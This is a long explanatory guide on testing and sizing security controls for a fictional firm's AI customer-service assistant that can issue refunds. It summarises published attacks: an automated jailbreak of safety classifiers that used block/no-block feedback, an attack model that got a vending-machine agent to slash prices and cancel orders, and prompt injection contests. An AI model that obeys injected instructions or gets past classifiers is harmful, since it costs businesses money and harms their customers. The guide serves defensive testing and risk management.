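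A new method can sharply reduce the time and cost of an attack. Only one attack fully succeeded in more than 3,700 hours of human attempts against Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to screen out harmful requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that beat the system with 660,000 queries for about $330. The attacker needed to see only whether the system blocked each input. The same method beat OpenAI's GPT-5 input classifier for about $210.

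The $330 leaves out months of research. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with help. Most criminals could not have carried out the attack at the time. The institute told both companies about the attack before publication, and both added protections.

It recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because this attack is hard to stop by judging one request at a time. Half a million blocked requests from a few accounts are easy to notice if someone counts them. Kestle can do the same by counting the emails its filter blocks from each sender.

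### Who should do the testing

The people who built the control should attack it first. Nasr and colleagues point out that designers are often best placed to find weaknesses in their own defences. But designers are also likely to miss the same attacks the control misses, so an engineer who did not write the refund tool should test the control next, followed by outsiders.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human contest participants together broke every case in a selected set, while automated search broke 69%. By July 2026, automated attackers could outperform human testers, at least where a developer could spend heavily on the attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack model that OpenAI trained at the scale of some of its largest post-training runs. The model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

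OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Kestle's testers can likewise learn a lot from a copy of the assistant, but an attacker who builds a good imitation can also practise on it without Kestle noticing.

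OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a large improvement, but the test used the same attacker as the training. An attacker with different methods might succeed more often, so results from outsiders are more informative here.

For a test to be independent, the testers should not have built the control, and their pay should not depend on the result. They should choose the attacks themselves and report their findings, unedited by the control's owner, to someone who can order a repair. They also need enough time and access. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence, since a test that relies on secrecy may only show that the testers ran out of time.

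Published tests meet these conditions to different degrees. Anthropic runs most of its own model tests in-house and brings in outside evaluators for some. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's statement that it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. Gray Swan also develops tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, but the partnership doesn't seem to have softened its prompt injection ranking, where an Nvidia model came last. That model had a compromise rate of 94.3% within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for the best model. Kestle could use this ranking to choose a model, but it would still have to arrange a test of its own refund tool.

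A tester's skill matters as much as their independence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, but a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Even an independent testing firm will probably find little if it sends Kestle two beginners. Kestle can ask the firm which flaws its assigned testers have found before.

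### How to run a test that means something

Before the test, Kestle and the testers should agree on what counts as a successful attack. In the contest, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also gave the user an answer that hid it. An employee who reads only the assistant's summary may therefore see nothing wrong. In Kestle's test, success should mean that a refund request reached the tool or money left a dummy account. Nasr and colleagues found that models were unreliable judges of whether an attack had worked, and checked every success by hand.

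Testers should also have some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Contest participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of that kind. It makes sense for Kestle to give its testers similar advantages, since an attacker may be a former employee.

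A clean report can mean that the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that its developers also tested with an adaptive attack program. The program got no useful signal from its failures, so it could not improve. The developers left these runs out of their results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Kestle can check for this by having the testers attack a copy of the assistant with the control switched off. If they fail there too, their failure against the real system doesn't show that the control works.

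A test report should give the version tested, the number of attempts, the hours of testing, the successes, and the attacks that nearly worked. An assistant that refused 300 crude attempts needs a different follow-up from one that withstood a week of attacks by two experts.

### When to test again

Annual testing is too slow for a system whose model can change overnight. Beard, whose firm sells security testing, writes that annual validation is under pressure because AI-enabled systems change continuously. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeated testing, especially after a structural change to the application. For the refund tool, Kestle should repeat its tests when:

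- the model provider releases a new version, or Kestle changes the model's instructions
- Kestle adds a tool, a data source or a permission
- an engineer changes the code of the refund tool or the document search
- someone publishes a new attack on a similar product
- Kestle has an incident, or a related control fails a test
- six months have passed without any of these.

Each round of testing needs both old and new attacks. Engineers call repeating the old ones a regression test, because it shows whether a former weakness has returned. Fixed sets of attacks work well for this, though they are a misleading measure of a control's strength. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks from earlier testing and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

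Tests need new attacks because attackers improve as well. This is partly why OpenAI trains its own frontier models as attackers, so that its defences face stronger attacks with each generation of models. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed ran several times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty in which Gray Swan offers prizes for successful attacks on AI agents already in commercial use.

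The nightly questions that Kestle uses to detect model changes can also cover the time between rounds. Suppose Kestle adds 100 test injections to these questions, and an update raises their success rate from almost zero to 2%. If the attempts are independent, one night's test would miss the change about 13% of the time, but seven nights of tests would almost certainly detect it.

### From a failed test to a correction

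A failed test can be a nonconformity even if Kestle set the requirement itself. If Kestle has written that the tool pays nothing without authorisation, the edited refund that grew to £190 clearly breaks that rule. A single failure is enough to show a nonconformity when the rule is enforced in code.

Requirements that involve a percentage need more careful wording. Suppose Kestle requires that fewer than 1 in 100 test injections lead to a tool call, and 1 of the 100 injections in a test does. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% meets the requirement, but would fail this test about 39% of the time by chance. Kestle should therefore write down how many new attempts the testers must make, and how many successful injections would mean the assistant fails, before anyone sees the result.

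The testers may also find something that no requirement covers, for instance that the assistant can promise a customer a refund in writing. The finding goes into the risk assessment as a new risk, and Kestle may then write a requirement for it.

For the edited refunds, clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 would lead Kestle through these steps:

1. **Contain the problem.** Kestle switches off the editing of refunds that afternoon. It then compares every edited refund since launch with the approvals on file, in case someone has already used the flaw.
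2. **Find the cause.** The check is in the code that creates refunds. A developer added editing six months later, and nobody extended the functional tests.
3. **Look for similar faults.** An engineer examines order cancellations and discount codes, which the same developer changed in the same way.
4. **Correct it.** Kestle moves the check into the payment function, which both creating and editing a refund have to use.
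5. **Verify the correction.** The testers who found the flaw repeat the attack and try variations of it. The original attack joins the nightly tests.

Verification should be a separate step because first repairs often fail, as Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak did. Kestle also has to update its risk treatment plan. If the repair will take weeks, a manager decides whether the tool stays on in the meantime and signs the decision.

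When a test produces 20 findings, Kestle has to decide which to fix first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scheme scores a jailbreak's severity (how much the attacker gains and how widely it applies) and likelihood (how easily someone could find and use it). The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

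The Forum's scheme concerns jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so the refund flaw would probably score zero, meaning that a company should deal with it through its ordinary security process. Kestle can still borrow the scheme's two questions and ask how much money a flaw could cost and how easily a stranger could use it. The edited refund needs a signed-in employee or a deceived assistant and could cost up to the price of each order, so it would probably rank near the top of the list.

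Kestle should keep failed test results along with the corrections. An auditor can then follow a recorded failure from the test to the repair and the retest, and see whether the management system worked. If a year's records contain no failures, the auditor should ask who did the testing and how hard they tried to find any.

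## How does an organisation decide how deep to go on each control?

Kestle cannot afford to have two skilled testers attack each of its controls for a week, so it has to decide how capable an attacker each control should withstand and how good the evidence for that should be. Several published schemes offer levels to choose from. OWASP and NIST attach a level to a whole system, IEC 62443 attaches one to each part of a system, and RAND defines its levels by the attacker the system has to stop.

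### One level for the whole system

OWASP gives each AISVS requirement a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical systems and other high-value targets. The organisation judges the risk of its system, picks a target level and gets a list of requirements to meet. OWASP advises at least Level 2 for most production systems. Kestle's assistant reads customers' emails, so Level 2 suits it even without the refund tool.

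Choosing a level this way is quick, but the levels mainly set how strong a control must be, rather than how much evidence is needed that it works. A Level 3 requirement usually describes a more demanding control, but a tester may still check it once, in ten minutes, and record a pass.

NIST's method has more steps. An organisation first rates the harm that would result from losing a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates limited harm as low, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system and determines its baseline, a ready-made selection of controls from SP 800-53. The low baseline has about 150 entries and the high one about 370. The organisation then tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, filling in values such as how often to scan for flaws, and adding controls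 for risks the baseline doesn't cover.

Suppose Kestle rates the assistant while it only answers questions. A leak of customers' emails would be serious, so confidentiality is moderate. A wrong answer or a day's outage would be a nuisance, so integrity and availability are low. The overall rating is moderate. When Kestle adds the refund tool, integrity rises to moderate because a false instruction can now move money. But the overall rating and the baseline stay the same, and the AISVS target could stay at Level 2. A company that stopped there would protect both versions in the same way.

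An organisation has to set the depth of its controls through tailoring. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline for predictive AI, shows how NIST plans to tailor its controls for AI. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline. It matches known attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53, identifies which are already in the baseline, and adapts controls to the use case. For example, least privilege is already in the baseline, and the outline adds that it covers services, models and data pipelines as well as human users.

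NIST asked reviewers whether the overlay should assume the moderate baseline. A company that rated its system low would lack some controls that the overlay assumes are in place. NIST planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by June 2026 but has missed that date.

### A level for each part of the system

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run factories and water plants. Surve and colleagues cite it as a framework that relates security expectations to how critical a system is and what its failure would cause. Engineers divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. They assess the risk in each zone and give the zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, Level 2 against deliberate attacks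 by simple means, and Levels 3 and 4 against sophisticated attackers with increasing resources and motivation. Once the system is running, the engineers assess the level each zone has achieved and compare it with the target.

Kestle could treat the refund tool and the order database as one zone with a target of Level 3, and the document search as another with a target of Level 2. If testers found that requests to an old internal address bypassed the token check, the refund zone might have achieved only Level 1, however good the software Kestle had bought for it. If the search zone had reached its target, Kestle would know to spend its money on the refund zone next.

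The requirements in IEC 62443 suit factories and do not address prompt injection. Kestle can borrow the standard's comparison of target and achieved levels and take its requirements from AISVS.

### Levels defined by the attacker

RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for protecting the weights of the most advanced AI models from theft.

| Level | Whom the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
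| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

To decide which measures belong at each level, the researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and interviewed 32 experts. They scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They then placed defences against an attack at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company needs defences against them only at SL4 or above.

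The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about state attackers. They also agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible AI-specific attacks were. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 therefore rest on weaker evidence than those for SL1 to SL3. RAND does not describe any of the lists as a complete standard or compliance regime.

RAND's levels cover the theft of weights but not data poisoning or most prompt injection. If Kestle's provider reports that it meets SL3, Kestle learns something about the provider's data centres and staff but very little about whether an email can trigger a refund. SL3 has a different meaning in IEC 62443, so a contract that mentions SL3 should name the scheme.

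### How developers have used RAND's levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their lists of measures. It also defines a "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends this level for models that would greatly help cyberattackers, SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

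Google gives a reason for each choice. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but argues that defenders could adapt and that a higher security level would hold back innovation too much. Readers who disagree can see the reasoning they are rejecting, and Kestle's records should make this possible too.

One weakness of the framework is that Google may accept a lower security level than it recommends if that level matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer followed this rule, none would have a reason to raise its security first.

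In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme to research know-how, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They point out that a developer that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights might reasonably aim for level 4 for the weights and level 2 for its know-how. At the highest levels, protecting know-how could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, so a developer has good reason not to set one level for everything.

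According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers does not reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The task force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls, written as an overlay to SP 800-53. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange.

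Kestle has a much smaller version of the same problem. It can tighten a refund limit in an afternoon, so it can start with a modest one. But after an incident it cannot create the logs it should have kept the month before, so it has to get the logging right from the start.

### Legal and contractual minimums

Law and contracts determine some of these decisions. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but it sets no numbered level. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err.

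According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponed high-risk rules will apply from their new dates in December 2027 and August 2028 even if the supporting standards are late. Just before the postponement became law, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that several European AI standards, covering cybersecurity among other subjects, were still in consultation or final approval. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants today may therefore have to judge for itself what "appropriate" means. A tool already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

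Kestle's model provider may face a separate duty that already applies. Under the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Providers can show this by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. As in RAND's approach, signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to naming the attackers that their security should stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders.

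The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can also carry out on-site inspections and demand access to records, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*. Kestle can ask its provider whether it signed that chapter and which attackers it named.

Kestle's assistant is probably not high-risk, so its minimum requirements come from other rules. UK and EU data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk for personal data, including customers' emails, whether or not the assistant has the refund tool. Businesses that take card payments also agree to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, which requires a penetration test of the systems that handle card data at least once a year and after significant changes. The refund tool falls under this requirement if it handles card numbers or could affect the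 systems that do.

A large customer may add its own terms. OWASP suggests that buyers cite specific AISVS requirements when they evaluate suppliers. A requirement in a signed contract is binding even if Kestle considers it excessive. Kestle should note the source of each minimum, because it may be able to renegotiate a customer's clause but not a law.

### Threat modelling

A legal minimum rarely settles how deep a particular control should be. Threat modelling is a way of working out who might attack a system, what they want, how they could get it and what stands in their way. An engineer, the customer service manager and someone from finance could make a first version for Kestle's assistant in an afternoon:

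1. They draw the system and mark every point where text or requests arrive from outside, such as customers' emails, software updates and the model provider's replies.
2. They list what an attacker could take or change, such as refund money, customers' addresses and salary files.
3. They name plausible attackers. For Kestle, these are a customer who wants free cookware, a fraud group that sends hundreds of emails, and a dishonest employee. A foreign intelligence service probably isn't interested in casserole dishes.
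4. They trace each attacker's routes through the system and write down every control along the way.
5. They estimate how difficult each route is for that attacker, and what Kestle would lose.

The result is a list of routes, each with the control that has to hold if the others fail. On the fraud group's route, an email gets past the filter, the model obeys it and requests a refund, and the refund tool compares the amount with the order. Because this comparison comes last, it has to withstand an attacker who already controls the model's output.

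Two of RAND's cautions apply to the final step. Its scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, so the overall risk is higher if many attackers try. RAND also warns that the cost of developing an attack can mislead, because capable attackers reuse their tools. A fraud group that spends a month perfecting an email for one shop's assistant can send it to 200 other shops the next day.

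Threat models also go out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make poorly resourced attackers increasingly capable. RAND's study, which Nevo led, scored how feasible attacks were in 2024. A patient amateur may now be able to carry out an attack that required a criminal syndicate then.

### Why depth should vary within one system

Threat modelling usually shows that a few controls provide most of the protection. An attacker who sends an injected instruction by email never reaches Kestle's login page, so stronger passwords don't stop this attack. If the refund tool refuses bad payments whatever the model requests, Kestle can accept a weaker email filter.

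The amount of evidence should also depend on how quickly someone would notice a failure. Staff would complain within the hour if the refund tool refused every request, but a log that stopped recording the passages the assistant had read might go unnoticed until an investigation months later. Kestle should therefore test the log more often than its importance alone would justify.

An organisation can set a decent minimum depth for every control and go deeper at a few points, much as NIST does with a baseline and tailoring. *CEDAR-42001* similarly sets higher maturity targets where a failure would do more damage. The minimum matters because people can misjudge which controls are important. In EchoLeak, the data left through an approved Microsoft address that probably looked harmless on a list. The risk of such mistakes is also a reasonable argument for uniform depth, which is easier to explain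 and audit.

### The assistant before and after it can issue refunds

As long as the assistant only answers questions, the worst likely outcome is a leak. With the refund and message tools, it can also lose Kestle money and write to customers in Kestle's name. An employee could also profit by placing an order, having it refunded and keeping the goods. A price limit would not stop this because the refund amount would be correct.

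Using the grades of evidence described earlier, from a written policy to continuous measurement, Kestle might choose these depths:

| Control | Answers only | With refunds and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Document access check | **Strength:** stops any employee from reading files beyond their permissions. **Evidence:** monthly functional test | No change |
| Email screening | **Strength:** stops attackers who copy known phrases. **Evidence:** stored test emails every quarter | Same strength. **Evidence:** new attack emails in every round |
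| Limits on outgoing data | **Strength:** stops an outsider who controls the model's answer. **Evidence:** one attack by skilled testers before launch | **Strength:** also limits messages to the address on the customer's order. **Evidence:** a repeat of the attack with the new tools connected |
| Permission to act | **Strength:** the assistant's account can only look up orders. **Evidence:** monthly check of the live settings | **Strength:** refund rules withstand an outsider who controls the model, and a dishonest employee. **Evidence:** a week of attack by skilled testers, nightly tests, and monthly comparison with payments and returned stock |
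| Logs | **Strength:** record each question, the passages read and the answer. **Evidence:** one exercise in tracing a planted instruction | **Strength:** the assistant's account cannot alter them. **Evidence:** the tracing exercise every quarter, using a planted refund |

Adding the refund tool changes the control on permission to act the most. That control costs almost nothing while the assistant can only look things up, but it becomes the most expensive of the five once the assistant can issue refunds. The document check stays the same because the refund tool does not give anyone a new way to read files.

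Email screening hardly changes either, even though the threat comes by email, because attackers who adapt get past most filters. Firmer refund rules would therefore protect Kestle more than a better filter would. The stock comparison is meant to catch a dishonest employee, since it would show a refund for goods that never came back.

Kestle needs to make these choices before it connects the tools. If testing takes a week and repairs take two more, a manager who has promised the refund feature for Monday will probably launch it without the evidence.

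### How much to spend

The schemes above produce levels and lists but do not show whether a control is worth its price. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model for this in 2002. A company will lose an amount *L* if a breach occurs, and the chance of a breach is *v* if it spends nothing more on security. In one version of the model, spending an amount *z* lowers that chance to *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how much protection each dollar buys. The company wants to minimise its total expected cost:

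total expected cost = *vL*/(α*z* + 1) + *z*

Suppose *v* is 0.2, the loss is $2 million and α is 0.00001. With no spending, the expected cost is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach to 10% and the expected loss to $200,000, so the total expected cost is $300,000.

The company does best by spending $100,000. After it has spent *z* dollars, the next dollar reduces the expected loss by α*vL*/(α*z* + 1)². This reduction starts at $4 and falls to $1 at $100,000, so any further spending would cost more than it saves.

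If the loss is $400,000, the first dollar spent on security saves only 80 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. With these values of *v* and α, spending is worthwhile only if the loss is more than $500,000.

For the types of breach curve that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spending is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. With the formula above, it is never more than 25%, which the $100,000 in the example reaches. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the result to AI agents, suggesting that the budget for human review, circuit breakers and record-keeping should not exceed a third of the expected harm. The limit is a useful warning against spending heavily on trivial risks, but other researchers have since found breach curves for which the best spending is higher.

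### Testing the model

The inputs are guesses. Few companies can say whether their chance of a breach is 5% or 20%, and α is even harder to estimate. The table shows what happens if the company spends $100,000 and one of its guesses is wrong.

| True situation | Best spending | Total cost at the best spending | Total cost at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guesses are right | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
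| Each dollar buys half as much protection | $83,000 | $366,000 | $367,000 |
| Each dollar buys a fifth as much protection | $0 | $400,000 | $433,000 |
| The chance of a breach is 5%, not 20% | $0 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| The chance of a breach is 40%, not 20% | $183,000 | $466,000 | $500,000 |

The error in the second row costs about $1,000, so the company needn't worry about small mistakes in α. Errors in the chance of a breach cost more, and errors in the size of the loss have the same effect. Kestle would do better to spend a day estimating the cost of a bad month of fraudulent refunds than to argue about the formula.

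The formula also leaves out how attackers respond to security spending. They may move on to an easier target, which makes the spending more effective than the formula predicts. Or they may adapt to the new defence, so that a filter that stops most attacks at first could stop few of them a few months later.

The loss is not fixed either. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an AI purchasing agent that reads hidden instructions on a supplier's web page and then orders from that supplier at 20% above the market price. It does this 40 times before the monthly review, whereas a clerk might have made the mistake once. In the formula, spending can lower only the chance of a breach, but a limit such as Kestle's £1,000 a day on unattended refunds lowers the loss and costs almost nothing.

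The model's most serious omission is harm to other people. Suppose a breach would cost the company $400,000 and its customers another $1.6 million in fraud and wasted time. The company should spend nothing if it counts only its own loss, but $100,000 if it counts everyone's. A company that relied on the model alone would leave its customers to bear a risk they did not choose. The risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 guards against this to some extent, because it covers harm to individuals and society. In a related point about the most advanced AI models, RAND says it is reasonable for organisations to set their own security needs when they mainly risk their own money, but a problem when the harm would spread to others.

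### When human approval is worth its cost

Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a way to decide how many of an agent's actions a person should check. If *c* is the cost of one review, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *a* the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

Here β reflects how unreviewed errors spread by feeding into later actions. Suppose a review costs Kestle £1 and β is 1.5. If the expected harm from an unreviewed refund is 30p, the cost is lowest when about 78% of refunds go through without review. If the expected harm is 80p, that share falls to about 8%. If it is £1 or more, a person should check every refund.

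At the 78% optimum, each refund costs 73p, only 2p less than with no review. Reviewing every refund raises the cost to £1. As Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured *h* or β for a real agent, so the 2p difference isn't meaningful. The formula is more useful for separating refunds into groups. Kestle might skip review for refunds under £20, where the expected harm is small, and review all the larger ones.

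Kestle also has to apply its legal and contractual minimums first. If a customer's contract includes the AISVS requirement for human approval of financial transfers, the share of transfers that skip review must be zero, whatever the formula gives.

### Recording the decision

The Statement of Applicability does not have to give a level for each control, so an auditor who sees "refund rules: applied" cannot tell how strong Kestle meant them to be. The entry can include a short reference to Kestle's risk register, which lists each risk with its treatment and owner.

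In the Statement of Applicability, the entry could read: "Refund rules. Additional control, not in Annex A. Needed for risk 14. In operation since October. Depth: see risk register." The register holds the rest:

| Field | Entry for risk 14 |
|---|---|
| Risk | An email or an employee causes an unjustified refund |
| Strength needed | Withstands an outsider who controls the model's output, and a dishonest employee |
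| Evidence needed | A week of attack by skilled testers before launch, nightly tests, monthly comparison with payments and returned stock |
| Evidence held | Attack completed in October, with one flaw repaired and retested. Nightly tests running. Stock comparison not yet started |
| Source of any minimum | Card payment contract, for penetration testing |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Accepted risk | Refunds under £20 go out without approval, up to £1,000 a day in total, contrary to AISVS |
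| Accepted by | Finance director, 3 November |
| Review | 1 May, or earlier if the model, the tools or the limits change |

The register lists the evidence needed and the evidence held in separate rows, just as IEC 62443 separates target and achieved levels. The rows show that Kestle launched the tool without the stock comparison it had decided it needed, so an auditor can ask why and the owner has a specific task to finish. A register listing only the evidence held would have looked complete.

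The owner needs enough authority to stop the refund tool, and the person who accepts the remaining risk should be answerable for the money. An engineer who built the tool should not fill either role alone. The finance director can reasonably accept the loss of £1,000 of Kestle's money a day, but has much less right to accept a leak of customers' addresses on their behalf. When the harm would fall on customers, Kestle should rely on the impact assessment and the legal minimums, and be slower to accept the remaining risk.

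A company with dozens of risks may want a score to rank them. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for AI systems, based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents sorted into 29 types of vulnerability. The score combines likelihood and impact, then adjusts the result for factors such as where the system operates and what controls remain. It can help Kestle decide which risk to discuss first, but it cannot show which attacker a control has to stop, so it should not replace the rows on strength and evidence.

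Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. A year is a long time for a tool that pays out money, so Kestle's six months seems sensible. Kestle should also record that an accepted risk expires on its review date. If nobody renews the acceptance by 1 May, refunds under £20 will again need a person's approval.
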